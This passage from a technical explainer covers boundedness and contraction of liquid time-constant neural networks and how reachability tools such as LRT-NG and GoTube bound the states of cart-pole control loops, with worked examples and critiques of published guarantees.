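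The proof does need g and h to have limited outputs. In the closed-form paper, Hasani and colleagues write that the three networks "could be selected arbitrarily", and a g with a plain linear output would have no limit. In the published code, Lechner and Hasani (2022), in *Source code for ncps.torch.cfc_cell*, pass g and h through tanh, so the state of a default CfC stays between −1 and 1. The code also has two other modes:

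- In the "no_gate" mode, the cell adds the gated output to the other one instead of mixing them, so the state stays between −2 and 2.
- The "pure" mode uses a version of the approximate LTC solution in which an unlimited linear output y appears both as a factor and inside a decaying exponential. The product |y|·e^(−|y|·t) never exceeds 0.37/t, so the state stays within 0.37·|A|/t of A. That is a tight limit for inputs one second apart. For a camera with 30 frames per second, if t is measured in seconds, it permits a distance of 11·|A|.

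### Do different starts lead to the same behaviour?

Control engineers usually expect a stable system to recover from a disturbance as well as keep its state bounded. A state can stay bounded without ever settling. *Liquid Resistance Liquid Capacitance Networks* (2024) reports that LTCs oscillate and proves that its modified neuron dampens the oscillations considerably.

A stronger property is contraction. A system contracts at rate c if any two of its trajectories under the same input approach each other at least as fast as e^(−c·t):

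|x₁(t) − x₂(t)| ≤ e^(−c·t)·|x₁(0) − x₂(0)|

In a contracting network, an error in the starting state decays to zero. A reachtube also becomes easier to compute, because the set of possible states shrinks by itself.

LTCs do not contract in general. Consider one neuron with state x, τ = 1, A = 1 and a connection to itself, so that f = 4·σ(10·(x − 0.5)). If x starts at 0.2, f is small, the leak dominates and x falls to about 0.04. If x starts at 0.4, the neuron excites itself and x rises to about 0.79. Both trajectories stay between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires, but the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.75. Such a neuron works as a memory, which a designer may want.

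Differentiating the right-hand side of the LTC equation with respect to x gives −1/τ − f + (A − x)·f′, where f′ is the slope of f. If this derivative is always below −c, the neuron contracts at rate c. For f = w·σ(s·(x − μ)), with positive w and s, the slope is at most w·s/4, and A − x is at most A. The neuron therefore contracts if A·w·s/4 is less than 1/τ. This sufficient condition fails in the example, where A·w·s/4 is 10 and 1/τ is 1.

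For a network, the same calculation requires each neuron's leak to exceed the combined effect of all its recurrent connections. The published code draws its initial values from fixed ranges. At the middle of those ranges, a connection has weight 0.5 and steepness 5.5, and the leak is 0.5. If the state is a distance of 1 from the connection's target level, that connection alone requires a leak of 0.69, so one typical connection is enough to break the condition. A network that fails this condition may still contract, because the condition is only sufficient, but a simple check of this kind will probably certify few LTCs with dense feedback.

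### Contraction in a liquid network for robot teams

Marino, Pacchierotti and Robuffo Giordano (2024), in *Liquid-Graph Time-Constant Network for Multi-Agent Systems Control*, set out to build contraction into a liquid design. Every robot in a team runs a copy of the same network and exchanges some of its state with the robots in range. For a robot without neighbours the equation is

dx/dt = −(b + f)·x + f·tanh(B·u)

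Here b is the leak, u is the input and B is a matrix of weights. f is the sum of two ReLU terms, one computed from the states and one from the inputs, so it is never negative. When there are neighbours, another term mixes in their states. Marino and colleagues show that states that start between −1 and 1 stay there if b is positive and the mixing matrices meet a sign condition.

Their contraction condition requires c ≥ 0, where c is the sum of the sizes of the leak, the neighbour mixing and the bias inside f, minus the size of the recurrent weights inside f. They then bound how far apart two copies of the network can drift if their inputs or communication graphs differ.

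The condition as printed doesn't guarantee contraction. One robot without neighbours is enough to show this. Let b = 0.1, let the recurrent weight and the bias inside f both be 1, and let the input be strong enough to bring tanh practically to 1 while adding nothing to f. Then c = 0.1 + 1 − 1 = 0.1, which satisfies the condition, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = −0.1·x + (x + 1)·(1 − x) = 1 − x² − 0.1·x

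A state that starts at −1 rises at a rate of 0.1, and one that starts at −0.9 rises at 0.28, so they move apart. After 1.5 seconds the gap has grown from 0.1 to about 0.55, whereas contraction at rate 0.1 would have reduced it to 0.086. Both states eventually settle at 0.95. The condition is wrong for two reasons. At x = −1 the function f is zero, so the bias adds nothing to the leak, yet c includes the bias in full. The recurrent weight is also multiplied by tanh(B·u) − x, which can be as large as 2, but c includes that weight only once. For this one-robot case, a leak larger than twice the recurrent weight would be enough for contraction.

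Marino and colleagues also derive a closed form, because in a team of robots each step of a numerical solver needs another round of messages to get the neighbours' latest states. The closed form needs only one round per update. As in the CfC, the final version replaces the exponential with a sigmoid. It adds an offset of π inside the sigmoid so that the gate starts at 0.96 instead of one half, which brings the formula closer to an actual solution that begins at the given state. They prove that the closed form keeps the contraction rate c of the original, but this guarantee is of little use while c itself can be wrong.

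In the experiment, simulated robots had to match one another's velocity and avoid collisions while a leader headed for a target that only it knew. The networks learned to imitate an expert controller that had full information about the team. Their data set contained 60 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each, with 4 to 15 robots. Each robot's network had 50 state features and shared only four of them, along with four input features. The researchers tested teams of up to 50 robots. The two liquid networks came closer to the expert than a gated graph network without liquid neurons, by up to 40 per cent on velocity matching and 10 per cent on the leader's progress. When the researchers cut the communication range from 4 metres to 2, every network performed worse.

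The results measure imitation and coordination over 2.5 seconds. They are not evidence of contraction, because the condition was only a penalty during training, and the optimiser can violate it to improve accuracy. Marino and colleagues don't report the values of c that the trained networks reached. The robots were simulated points that accelerated on command, and tests on real drones are left to future work.

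### The 2026 conditions for firing-rate networks

More recent theory gives less restrictive conditions, but for simpler networks. *Contracting Neural Networks* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) studies the firing-rate network, dx/dt = −x + Ψ(W·x + B·u), and the closely related Hopfield network, in which Ψ acts on the states before the weights do. W is a matrix of weights and Ψ is an activation function such as tanh, applied to each neuron separately. The conditions are linear matrix inequalities, a type of constraint that standard software can check. They use the fact that common activation functions never decrease, and so allow weight matrices that earlier conditions would have rejected.

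These conditions do not cover the LTC equation. In both of their networks, the state decays at a fixed rate and the activation function only adds to the rate of change. In an LTC, f also multiplies the state. This makes the network "liquid", but the product f·x does not fit the form used in their proofs. Their results do apply to a CT-RNN with a single-layer f and the same time constant for every neuron, since measuring time in units of τ turns it into a firing-rate network.

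### A pole that falls while the network stays within its limits

Suppose a pole's lean y, in degrees, follows the simplified equation dy/dt = y + u, where u is the controller's push. Without a push, the lean grows exponentially. The controller is one LTC neuron with state x, τ = 1 and A = 1, and u = 10·(x − 0.5). The theorem guarantees that x stays between 0 and 1, so u stays between −5 and 5.

If the pole starts at 6 degrees, even the strongest push back leaves dy/dt = 6 − 5 = 1, and the lean keeps growing. It is at least 5 + e^t degrees, so it passes 12 degrees, the edge of the unsafe set, within 1.95 seconds. No weights can prevent this, because the limit on the state also limits the push, which is too weak here.

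The neuron can push hard enough to save a pole that starts at 4 degrees, but the equation doesn't guarantee that it will. Training might have left f equal to 1 for every input. A state that starts at 0.5 then stays at 0.5, the push is always zero, and the pole passes 12 degrees after 1.1 seconds. This neuron also contracts, at a rate of 2, and ignoring the input is an easy way to contract.

LTC networks can approximate any bounded motion of a smooth dynamical system over a finite time, so the form of the equation does not rule out steering that takes a car off the road.

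To prove that the pole stays up, an analyst has to examine y and x together. The sign test at the edges of a region still works in this larger space, and some designers use it to impose a forward invariant set on the plant, but the signs then depend on the plant's equation and the trained weights. The theorem about the state makes a reachability calculation easier. For the cart and pole with 19 LTC neurons, it gives limits in advance for 19 of the 23 state variables, but not for the four that describe the plant and determine whether the pole falls.

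## How is a reachable set computed for a liquid network in a control loop?

The usual way to examine the plant and the neurons together is to compute a reachtube for both as one system of differential equations.

### One equation for the plant and the neurons

Let p be the plant's state and n the neurons' states. Each changes at a rate that depends on both:

dp/dt = a(p, n)

dn/dt = b(p, n)

*Robustness Analysis of Continuous-Depth Neural Networks* (Neubauer, 2023) combines both lists of variables into one vector, x = (p, n), which gives a single equation dx/dt = r(x). A verification tool can then treat a neuron like any other state variable. The method requires r to be Lipschitz continuous and the equation's solutions to exist for all later times.

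Gruenbacher, Cyranka and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Reachtubes*, applied this to a cart and pole steered by eight LTC neurons. (Gruenbacher is Neubauer's earlier surname.) Their loop has 4 + 8 = 12 states. The equation for the pole's turning speed ω shows how the two halves connect:

dω/dt = [g·sin θ − cos θ·(u + m·l·ω²·sin θ)/M] / [l·(4/3 − m·cos²θ/M)]

Here θ is the pole's lean, g is gravity, m = 0.1 kg is the pole's mass, M = 1.1 kg is the mass of cart and pole together, and l = 0.5 m is half the pole's length. The push u comes from the neurons' states v₁ to v₈ as u = 10·tanh(Σ aᵢ·vᵢ + b), so it stays between −10 and 10 newtons. Each neuron follows

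dvᵢ/dt = (1/cᵢ)·[kᵢ·(eᵢ − vᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·Gᵢⱼ·(Aᵢⱼ − vᵢ)]

where c is the neuron's capacitance, k its leak, e its resting level and A the target level of each connection. Gᵢⱼ is the gate, a sigmoid of the sending neuron's state vⱼ. This is the LTC equation with one gate per connection.

The printed equation sums only over the eight neurons, so it has no term for the cart and the pole. A network that followed this equation would push the cart the same way whatever the pole did. The team's printed equation for its CT-RNN controller does include the four readings from the cart and pole, so the omission is presumably a mistake in the printed formula.

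### Carrying a box forward

The simplest reachtube is a sequence of boxes, each with one interval per state variable. Interval arithmetic extends ordinary operations to intervals, so adding [1, 2] to [3, 5] gives [4, 7]. The result of each operation contains every possible outcome. To move a box forward by one time step, a tool evaluates the rate of change over the whole box, multiplies it by the step size and adds the product to the box. A sound tool also adds an interval for the error of the step formula and rounds outwards.

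A single LTC neuron shows the weakness of this method. If τ = 1, A = 1, the state x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and f lies between 0.2 and 0.4, then f·(A − x) lies between 0.08 and 0.24 and −x lies between −0.6 and −0.4. Their sum, the rate of change, lies between −0.52 and −0.16. After a step of 0.1 seconds, the new interval for x runs from 0.4 − 0.052 = 0.348 to 0.6 − 0.016 = 0.584, so its width has grown from 0.2 to 0.236.

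The neuron's leak draws the states together. Computing the same step separately for each pair of x and f gives results between 0.372 and 0.556, a width of 0.184. The interval calculation gave a wider range because it combined the starting value 0.6 with the rate −0.16, which occurs only at 0.4. Interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of x as a separate unknown, and numerical analysts call the resulting excess width the dependency problem.

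### The wrapping effect

Boxes also grow when the set of states rotates, which is known as the wrapping effect. If a square of side 1 rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has side √2, or about 1.41. If a tool keeps only this box and rotates it by another 45 degrees, the next box has side 2. After eight such steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box has side (√2)⁸ = 16 and 256 times the square's area. Neubauer uses 45-degree rotations to illustrate this effect.

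Shorter steps make the growth worse. A one-degree step multiplies the side by only 1.017, but the 360 steps in a full turn multiply it by about 480. As the steps shrink, the factor for a full turn approaches e^(2π), about 535. The state of an oscillating control loop rotates the same way in the plane of position and speed, so a naive tool inflates its reachtube even when the oscillations do not grow.

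The standard remedy is Rudolf Lohner's method, which extracts the rotation from each step and turns the coordinate axes along with the set, so a pure rotation adds no width. In a nonlinear system, however, different parts of the set turn by different amounts, and a tool using the method has to enclose the difference. CAPD, a library for computer-assisted proofs, uses Lohner's method. Flow\*, another widely used tool, represents each set by a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the remainder, which lets it describe curved sets.

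### From a worm's reflex to recurrent networks

Another family of methods simulates one trajectory and bounds how far nearby trajectories can stray from it. *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans* (Islam, DeFrancisco and colleagues, 2015) applied this approach, before anyone had built an LTC controller, to the nerve circuit that makes the worm back away when someone taps its dish. The paper used a nine-neuron model that biologists had published in 1996. The model's chemical synapses have the same gated form as an LTC's, but the circuit also has gap junctions, which are direct electrical links that carry current both ways.

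The worm reverses if the neuron AVA is more strongly excited than the neuron AVB after the tap. The team therefore checked whether AVA's potential stays above AVB's throughout a set interval for every state in the reachtube. They ran similar checks for the two other responses, speeding up and not reacting. The conductances of the gap junctions vary from worm to worm, so the team added them to the model as extra states whose rate of change is zero, which lets one reachtube cover a range of worms.

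To build the tube, their algorithm computes an upper bound λ on the rate at which nearby states can separate along the simulated trajectory. Two trajectories that start a distance δ apart are then at most δ·e^(λt) apart after time t. If λ is negative, the system contracts and the tube narrows. When a tube is too wide to show whether the property holds, the algorithm covers the starting set with smaller balls and tries again.

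In the one-conductance test on the intact circuit, the researchers let p = 10/g vary from 0.01 to 1, where g is the normalised conductance of one sensory neuron's gap junctions. They proved reversal for p between 0.01 and 0.214 and acceleration for p between 0.63 and 1. They could prove neither in the gap between these ranges, which is about two-fifths of the interval. When two conductances varied, they proved reversal over a square of side 0.0005, and when three varied, over a cube of side 0.0001.

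Islam and colleagues report that reversal dominates, consistent with experiments on real worms. But in the two-conductance runs, the squares for reversal and acceleration had the same side length in p, and their areas in g are about 2,268 and 0.00016, respectively. This difference depends on where the team placed the squares, so it is weak evidence about how often worms reverse.

*Probabilistic reachability analysis of the tap withdrawal circuit in caenorhabditis elegans* (Islam, Wang, Hasani and colleagues, 2016) followed up by estimating how probable each response is. It models each response as a hybrid automaton with uncertain parameters, which switches between sets of differential equations. The team combined statistical tests with a δ-decision procedure, which decides whether a state is reachable up to a small numerical tolerance δ. *SReach* (2014) describes a tool that works on the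 same principle. The team estimated the response probabilities correctly for four groups of worms with some neurons removed, and predicted them for two groups that the original biologists had not tested.

*Neuronal Circuit Policies* (2018) modelled the neurons and synapses of the same reflex circuit, and *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed to Learn Simple Robotic Control?* (2018) explored using the circuit to control robots. Engineers therefore wanted to verify the gated equations as control software, after the 2015 team had verified them as a model of biology.

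The first attempts to compute reachable sets for artificial continuous-time networks were unsuccessful. Musau and Johnson (2018), in *Verification of Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks (Benchmark Proposal)*, offered two CT-RNNs with five neurons each as test problems. One reproduces a flow that settles at the origin, and the other imitates a damped pendulum under a driving force. In simulation both followed the original systems closely, with maximum errors of 0.0096 and 0.0022. Neither Flow\* nor C2E2, a tool from the same line of work as the worm study, could produce usable reachtubes for either network. Musau and Johnson do not give the settings or starting sets they tried, so the failure could partly reflect those choices. Still, the number of neurons is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, since the worm's circuit has nine.

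### Lagrangian reachability

The tool that eventually handled an LTC loop grew out of the worm work. In *Lagrangian Reachability*, Cyranka, Islam and colleagues (2017) still followed one trajectory and bounded its neighbours, but they replaced the single rate λ with a matrix describing how the flow stretches the starting set in every direction. They named the method after the Lagrangian description of flows, which follows each particle from its starting point, and called their tool LRT.

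The matrix, written F(t), is the deformation gradient. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in state i at time t for each unit of change in state j at the start. At time 0, F is the identity matrix, because nothing has moved yet. After that it follows the variational equation

dF/dt = J(x(t))·F

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of r with respect to each state. For the cart and pole with eight neurons, F has 12 × 12 = 144 entries, which the tool computes alongside the 12 states.

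Suppose the starting set is a ball of radius δ₀, and let the stretching factor Λ be the largest stretch by F over all starting points in the ball. By the mean value theorem, a ball of radius Λ·δ₀ around the centre's trajectory contains the whole reachable set. A sound tool can't compute F for infinitely many starting points, so it computes an interval for each of F's 144 entries and uses the largest stretch by any matrix with entries in those intervals as an upper bound on Λ.

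The motion of a pole with no one pushing it illustrates F. With a suitable unit of time, its lean θ and turning speed ω obey dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = θ. If ω = θ, the pole falls away from upright and its lean grows as e^t. If ω = −θ, it rises towards upright and its lean shrinks as e^(−t). After one unit of time, a small circle of starting states becomes an ellipse with the same area, 2.72 times as long as the circle in one direction and 0.37 times as wide in the other. A circle enlarged by the stretching factor of 2.72 has 7.4 times the area of the ellipse. After two units, the corresponding ratio is 55, and in 12 dimensions the excess volume can be far greater.

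The tool therefore measures distance using an invertible matrix P, called the metric. The points x with |P·x| ≤ δ form an ellipsoid whose shape depends on P. Any invertible P gives a sound bound, because the tool recomputes the stretching factor in the chosen metric, but a bad choice makes the tube wider than necessary.

### What LRT-NG changed

LRT chose the metric that made the stretching factor smallest. Gruenbacher and colleagues call a formula from that approach "a correct result for the wrong optimization problem", since a small stretching factor doesn't guarantee a small set. In the pole example the circle already has the smallest possible factor, 2.72, and still wastes most of its area. Their successor tool, LRT-NG, minimises the ellipsoid's volume instead, using

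P = P₀·F⁻¹

where P₀ is the metric at the start and F is the gradient along the centre's trajectory. Multiplying by F⁻¹ undoes the stretch, so the ellipsoid is the image of the starting ball under the linearised flow. For the pole, it is exactly the thin ellipse.

No metric P gives an ellipsoid of smaller volume than P = P₀·F⁻¹. In n dimensions, the volume is proportional to Λⁿ·δ₀ⁿ/det P, where Λ is the largest factor by which the matrix P·F·P₀⁻¹ stretches any direction. That matrix multiplies volumes by det P·det F/det P₀, so Λⁿ must be at least this number. The volume is therefore at least a fixed multiple of δ₀ⁿ·det F/det P₀, whatever P is. With P = P₀·F⁻¹, Λ is 1 and the volume equals that minimum.

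The theorem uses only the gradient at the centre, but LRT-NG uses the largest stretch over the whole interval matrix, which is greater than 1 in the new metric whenever the intervals have any width. The chosen ellipsoid is therefore the best one for the linearised flow, but nobody has proved that it is the best for the enclosure LRT-NG computes.

LRT-NG makes two further changes to reduce the overestimation caused by interval arithmetic. First, it computes a ball as well as the ellipsoid, each with its own stretching factor. Both contain the reachable set, so their intersection does too. Suppose interval arithmetic has inflated the pole's ellipse by 30 per cent, to half-lengths of 3.53δ₀ and 0.48δ₀, and the circle by 10 per cent, to a radius of 3δ₀. The ellipse extends beyond the circle at both ends, so a box around the intersection can have a half-length of 3δ₀ instead of 3.53δ₀. Second,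 LRT-NG handles the centre differently. The solver returns a small box for the centre's new position, and LRT carried that box forward along with its wrapping error. LRT-NG restarts from the midpoint of the box and adds the possible error to the radius.

One time step of LRT-NG then goes as follows:

1. Advance the centre, take the midpoint of the result as the new centre, and update the error bound for the radius.
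2. Advance the interval matrix of gradients, with the Jacobian evaluated over a box that encloses the current set. LRT-NG uses Lohner's method here to reduce wrapping.
3. Compute the new metric from the centre's gradient.
4. Find the stretching factor in the new metric and in the ordinary one, which gives an ellipsoid and a ball.
5. Draw a box around their intersection, for use in the next step.

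The tool uses the box from one step to bound the Jacobian in the next, so a wider box gives looser bounds, which lead to a larger stretching factor and a still wider box. Once this cycle becomes self-sustaining, the tube grows without limit within a few steps, which researchers call blowup.

### The cart-pole runs

Gruenbacher and colleagues ran LRT-NG, LRT, Flow\* and CAPD on two cart-pole loops, one controlled by the eight LTC neurons and the other by a CT-RNN of the same size, which the paper calls a neural ODE. In both loops, at the centre of the starting set, the cart was stationary in the middle and the pole leaned by 0.001 radians, about 0.06 degrees.

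| | LTC controller | CT-RNN controller |
|---|---|---|
| States | 12 (4 plant, 8 neurons) | 12 (4 plant, 8 neurons) |
| Starting radius in each state | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Time step | 1 microsecond | 10 microseconds |
| Time span compared | 0.35 seconds | 1 second |
| Average volume of LRT-NG's tube | 4.49 × 10⁻³³ | 3.9 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Flow\*, CAPD and LRT | All blew up | All blew up |

The paper's text gives slightly different end points from its table. According to the text, LRT-NG got as far as 0.57 seconds with the LTC, while Flow\* blew up before 0.29 seconds and CAPD before 0.33. With the CT-RNN, neither Flow\* nor CAPD got past 0.135 seconds. In Neubauer's later comparison over 10 seconds, LRT-NG blew up on both loops.

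A volume of 4.49 × 10⁻³³ seems extremely small because it is a product of twelve small lengths. A 12-dimensional ball with that volume has a radius of about 0.002, or 20 times the starting radius. For the CT-RNN, the equivalent radius is 0.006, about 60 times the starting radius, over a time span nearly three times as long. For the LTC, the equivalent radius is about 0.03 for CAPD's tube before it blew up and 0.86 for Flow\*'s, which is useless for a lean measured in radians. These radii are averages over time and direction, so the tube may be much wider along one state, such as the pole's lean.

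The researchers write that LRT-NG was the only tool able to "verify" these loops. By "verify" they mean that its tube stayed finite, since they did not check it against an unsafe set. The claim covers only the tools they ran. They left CORA, another established reachability tool, for future work, and excluded C2E2 because it needs an unsafe set to build its tube. Neubauer limits the claim to what was known at the time.

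The paper's other benchmarks show that the number of states can't be the whole explanation for the difficulty. LRT-NG, Flow\* and CAPD all computed reachable sets for a cart-pole over 10 seconds, in one-millisecond steps, when a linear controller replaced the network and the starting radius stayed the same. All three also did so for a 17-state quadcopter over 2 seconds, from a starting radius 50 times larger. Neither system contains a sigmoid or tanh, and the quadcopter's equations consist only of sums and products of states.

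### Why gates and stiffness strain the tools

In the CT-RNN controller, each neuron follows dh/dt = −h + tanh(…), where the tanh is applied to a weighted sum of all the states. The eight neurons need eight tanh functions, and the leak is exactly 1. In the LTC, each neuron has a separate sigmoid gate for each of its eight incoming connections, so there are at least 64 gates. Each gate multiplies the receiving neuron's own state.

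This product causes two problems for an interval method. First, it puts the gates into the leak, so the rate at which a disturbance dies out is an interval, whereas the CT-RNN's leak is a known number. Second, it makes the Jacobian more uncertain. The effect of neuron j on neuron i is the slope of the gate times the distance A − vᵢ, so the tool has to multiply two intervals where the CT-RNN needs only the slope. Both intervals depend on the same states, so their product also suffers from the dependency problem.

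Flow\*'s polynomials keep track of such dependencies, but lose some of them when handling the gates. A sigmoid isn't a polynomial, so Flow\* approximates each gate with one and adds the error to the interval remainder. It then multiplies the approximation by another polynomial. A polynomial of degree 4 in 12 variables has up to 1,820 terms, and the product of two of them has degree 8 and up to 125,970 terms. To keep the calculation manageable, Flow\* cuts the product back to degree 4 and moves the higher-degree terms into the remainder. The remainder doesn't record which states the error came from, so later steps treat it as an ordinary interval.

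Stiffness makes this worse. Suppose one neuron has a time constant of 0.01 seconds. Over 0.35 seconds, a difference in its starting state shrinks by a factor of e³⁵, about 10¹⁵. A naive interval calculation, like the one for the single neuron above, adds the leak's effect to the width instead of subtracting it, so the width grows by the same factor. Shorter steps do not help, because more of them are needed. Tools that carry the gradient avoid this error, but they still need steps short enough to follow the fastest neuron, even when the pole hardly moves between steps. LRT-NG used steps a thousand times shorter for the LTC than for the linear controller, and needed 350,000 of them to cover 0.35 seconds. If each step widened the tube by one part in 100,000, the tube would end up 33 times as wide.

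Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed to the failures. The LTC and the CT-RNN were trained separately and may differ in the sharpness of their gates and the speed of their neurons, so the shorter span for the LTC does not prove that gating is the cause. A fair test would train several controllers of each kind and record their fastest time constants and when blow-up occurs. Musau and Johnson had warned that verification tools' performance depends on stiffness, and Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that sound methods still have difficulty with stiff, high-dimensional systems over long spans. They proposed stochastic methods as a complement, and members of the team later built the statistical tool GoTube.

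## What does a statistical reachtube add, and how strong is its guarantee?

GoTube encloses the LTC cart-pole loop for 10 seconds, compared with less than one second for LRT-NG. It simulates many trajectories from time zero and draws a ball around them at each chosen time. Because it doesn't compute each ball from the previous one, an overly wide ball at one time doesn't affect the next. However, the simulated sample may miss the trajectory that strays farthest.

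### Why the surface is enough

Let x₀ be the centre of the starting ball and χ(t, x) the state at time t of the trajectory that starts at x. The distance between that trajectory and the centre's is

d(x) = |χ(t, x) − χ(t, x₀)|

A ball around χ(t, x₀) contains the whole reachable set if its radius is at least the largest value of d(x) over the starting ball. The reachability problem then becomes finding this maximum at each time.

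*On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) explains that the search can ignore the inside of the starting ball. If the equation is Lipschitz continuous, two trajectories that start apart never meet, because only one trajectory passes through each state at a given time. So the flow can bend and stretch the ball, but cannot tear it or press two points together. A point that starts inside the ball stays inside the deformed ball, surrounded by other reachable states. One of those neighbours lies slightly farther from the centre's trajectory, so the farthest point must come from the surface.

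The argument requires a starting ball with as many dimensions as the system has states. The cart-pole test meets this condition because it perturbs all 12 states, including the eight neurons. In practice, the neurons would usually start at exactly 0, and only the four cart and pole states would be uncertain. The starting set would then be a four-dimensional ball in a 12-dimensional space, like a sheet of paper in a room. The flow can fold this set so that a point from its inside ends up farthest away, so an analyst would have to sample the inside as well.

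### SLR, the method that was too slow

The 2020 paper turned this search into a method called Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR). SLR picks a random point on the surface and climbs from it, by following the gradient, to a nearby peak of d. Around each visited point it draws a cap, a round patch of the surface in which no point can exceed an agreed limit. The limit is μ·m, where m is the largest distance found so far and μ is a tightness factor slightly above 1. If Λ is an upper bound on the stretching factor, the radius of the cap around x is

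r = (μ·m − d(x)) / Λ

SLR computes Λ with interval arithmetic, so the caps are certain. Only their coverage is random, so the method samples until the caps contain the farthest point with the required probability.

The SLR paper offered proofs and no experiments, yet claimed that the approach "scales up to large-scale, real-life Neural ODEs". *GoTube* (Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) tested this claim by implementing SLR and fixing its inefficient sampling and vanishing gradients. SLR still took too long, even for the Dubins car, a model with three states. *GoTube* attributes this to the interval bound on the stretching factor and to the computation needed for climbing and for simulating many starting points. A loose bound makes Λ large and the caps small, so SLR needs more of them. According to Neubauer, a loose bound blows up the set in LRT-NG and the running time in SLR.

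### How GoTube works

GoTube drops the climbing and the interval arithmetic. It estimates from the sample how much the stretching factor varies, and uses the estimate to draw the caps. At each time step it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random points on the surface of the starting ball.
2. Integrate the centre and all the sampled points forward with an ordinary numerical solver, in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).
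3. Find m, the largest distance between a sampled trajectory and the centre's.
4. Compute a local stretching factor λₓ for each sampled point x, the largest stretch by the deformation gradient F at x.
5. Estimate Δλ, a high quantile of the variation in the stretching factor. The variation between two points is the difference of their stretching factors divided by the distance between them.
6. Compute a cap radius for each sample.
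7. Compute the probability that the caps contain the farthest point. If it is below the required confidence 1 − γ, draw another batch and repeat.
8. Draw a ball of radius μ·m around the centre's trajectory.

The cap radius follows from a short calculation. If a point y lies at a distance of at most r from x, the stretching factor between them should be at most λₓ + Δλ·r. The distance of y from the centre's trajectory is then at most

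d(x) + (λₓ + Δλ·r)·r

Setting this equal to the limit μ·m gives a quadratic equation for r, whose solution is

r = [−λₓ + √(λₓ² + 4·Δλ·(μ·m − d(x)))] / (2·Δλ)

For a starting ball of radius 1 with λₓ = 2, m = 1.8, d(x) = 1.5 and μ = 1.1, the limit μm is 1.98, which exceeds d(x) by 0.48. If the stretching factor were the same everywhere, the cap radius would be 0.48/2 = 0.24. It falls to 0.217 with Δλ = 1 and to 0.177 with Δλ = 4. A sample with a smaller d(x) but the same λₓ and Δλ gets a larger cap.

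A smaller factor μ gives a tighter ball but takes longer to compute, because it shrinks the caps and GoTube then needs more samples. With μ = 1.1, the ball is 10 per cent wider than the farthest sample requires, which in 12 dimensions makes its volume 3.1 times as large. An analyst can start with a large μ and reduce it only at the times when the ball touches an unsafe state, as Gruenbacher and colleagues suggested for SLR.

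### Results for the cart and pole

The team ran GoTube on the same two cart-pole loops as LRT-NG, with the same starting radius of 0.0001. They used μ = 1.1 throughout and limited each run to one hour on a workstation with one GPU. The last column of the table gives the radius of a 12-dimensional ball with the stated average volume.

| Controller | Time span | Confidence | Average volume | Equivalent radius |
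|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC | 0.35 s | 90% | 2.6 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.0009 |
| LTC | 0.35 s | 99% | 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ | 0.0009 |
| LTC | 10 s | 95% | 8.7 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.021 |
| CT-RNN | 1 s | 90% | 9.9 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.0017 |
| CT-RNN | 1 s | 99% | 1.2 × 10⁻³³ | 0.0018 |
| CT-RNN | 10 s | 95% | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.026 |

At 0.35 seconds, GoTube's tube for the LTC has about one nine-thousandth of the volume of LRT-NG's, which in 12 dimensions means a radius a little under half as large. The longer time span is the bigger gain. Over 10 seconds, the tubes from all four interval-based tools blew up, while GoTube's average ball had a radius about 200 times that of the starting ball.

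The confidence labels are not entirely consistent. The LTC's volume of 4.9 × 10⁻³⁷ appears at 99 per cent confidence in one comparison and at 95 per cent in another. For the CT-RNN at one second, the tube at 95 per cent has a volume of 8.8 × 10⁻³⁴, smaller than the tube at 90 per cent. Random differences between runs could explain the smaller volume, but in that case the volumes are only a rough guide to the effect of the confidence level.

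Of five classical systems without neural networks, GoTube gave the smallest tube for two and tied for a third. LRT-NG was better for a robot arm and a heart cell, where its tube had about a twelfth of the volume of GoTube's. When Gruenbacher and colleagues made the robot arm's starting ball ten times wider, GoTube's tube had less than 1/200 of the volume of LRT-NG's over 2.5 seconds. GoTube therefore seems to have the advantage for large starting sets and long time spans, where interval methods overestimate the reachable set most.

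The largest system in the paper is a 16-neuron CT-RNN, trained on recorded data and then examined for oscillations over 2 seconds. The paper describes it as twice as complex as anything LRT-NG could handle. It has twice as many neurons, but the cart-pole loop already had 12 states, so the number of states grew by only a third. The network ran without a plant and is not an LTC. The one-hour limit did not apply to this run or to two others, in which CT-RNNs controlled a pendulum and an unstable linear system, and some runs took several hours.

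### One moment or the whole tube?

For each chosen time, GoTube's theorems bound the probability that the ball at that time is too small. If each of 100 balls has a 1 per cent chance of being too small, the chance that at least one is too small can be much higher than 1 per cent. A guarantee for each time therefore doesn't give the same guarantee for the whole tube, although Gruenbacher and colleagues write that SLR's guarantee does extend to the tube because a tube is a series of sets.

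SLR draws fresh samples at every step, so failures at different steps are independent. In the worst case under the theorem, the probability that all 100 balls are large enough is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. GoTube keeps its samples from one step to the next, so its failures tend to coincide, which makes it more likely that all the balls are large enough. But the theorem doesn't establish how strongly the failures coincide, so the guaranteed confidence for the whole tube could be anywhere between 0 and 99 per cent.

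An analyst can get 99 per cent confidence for a whole tube of 100 steps by requiring 99.99 per cent at each step, since the failure probabilities then add up to at most 1 per cent. The number of samples needed for coverage is proportional to the logarithm of γ, so it only doubles. GoTube would also have to estimate Δλ at a higher quantile, which needs more data. The published tubes do not include this correction.

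The balls also enclose the states only at the chosen times, so a proof that the pole never passes a certain angle would have to bound its motion between those times too.

### Do the caps contain the farthest point?

SLR turns the caps into a probability with the formula

p = 1 − Π(1 − aₓ)

Here aₓ is the share of the surface that the cap around x covers, and the product runs over all the random samples. If every cap had the same fixed size, p would be the exact probability that at least one cap contains the farthest point, but a cap's size depends on where it lies. Samples far from the farthest point usually have a small d(x), so they get the largest caps and contribute most to p, although those caps are the least likely to contain the farthest point.

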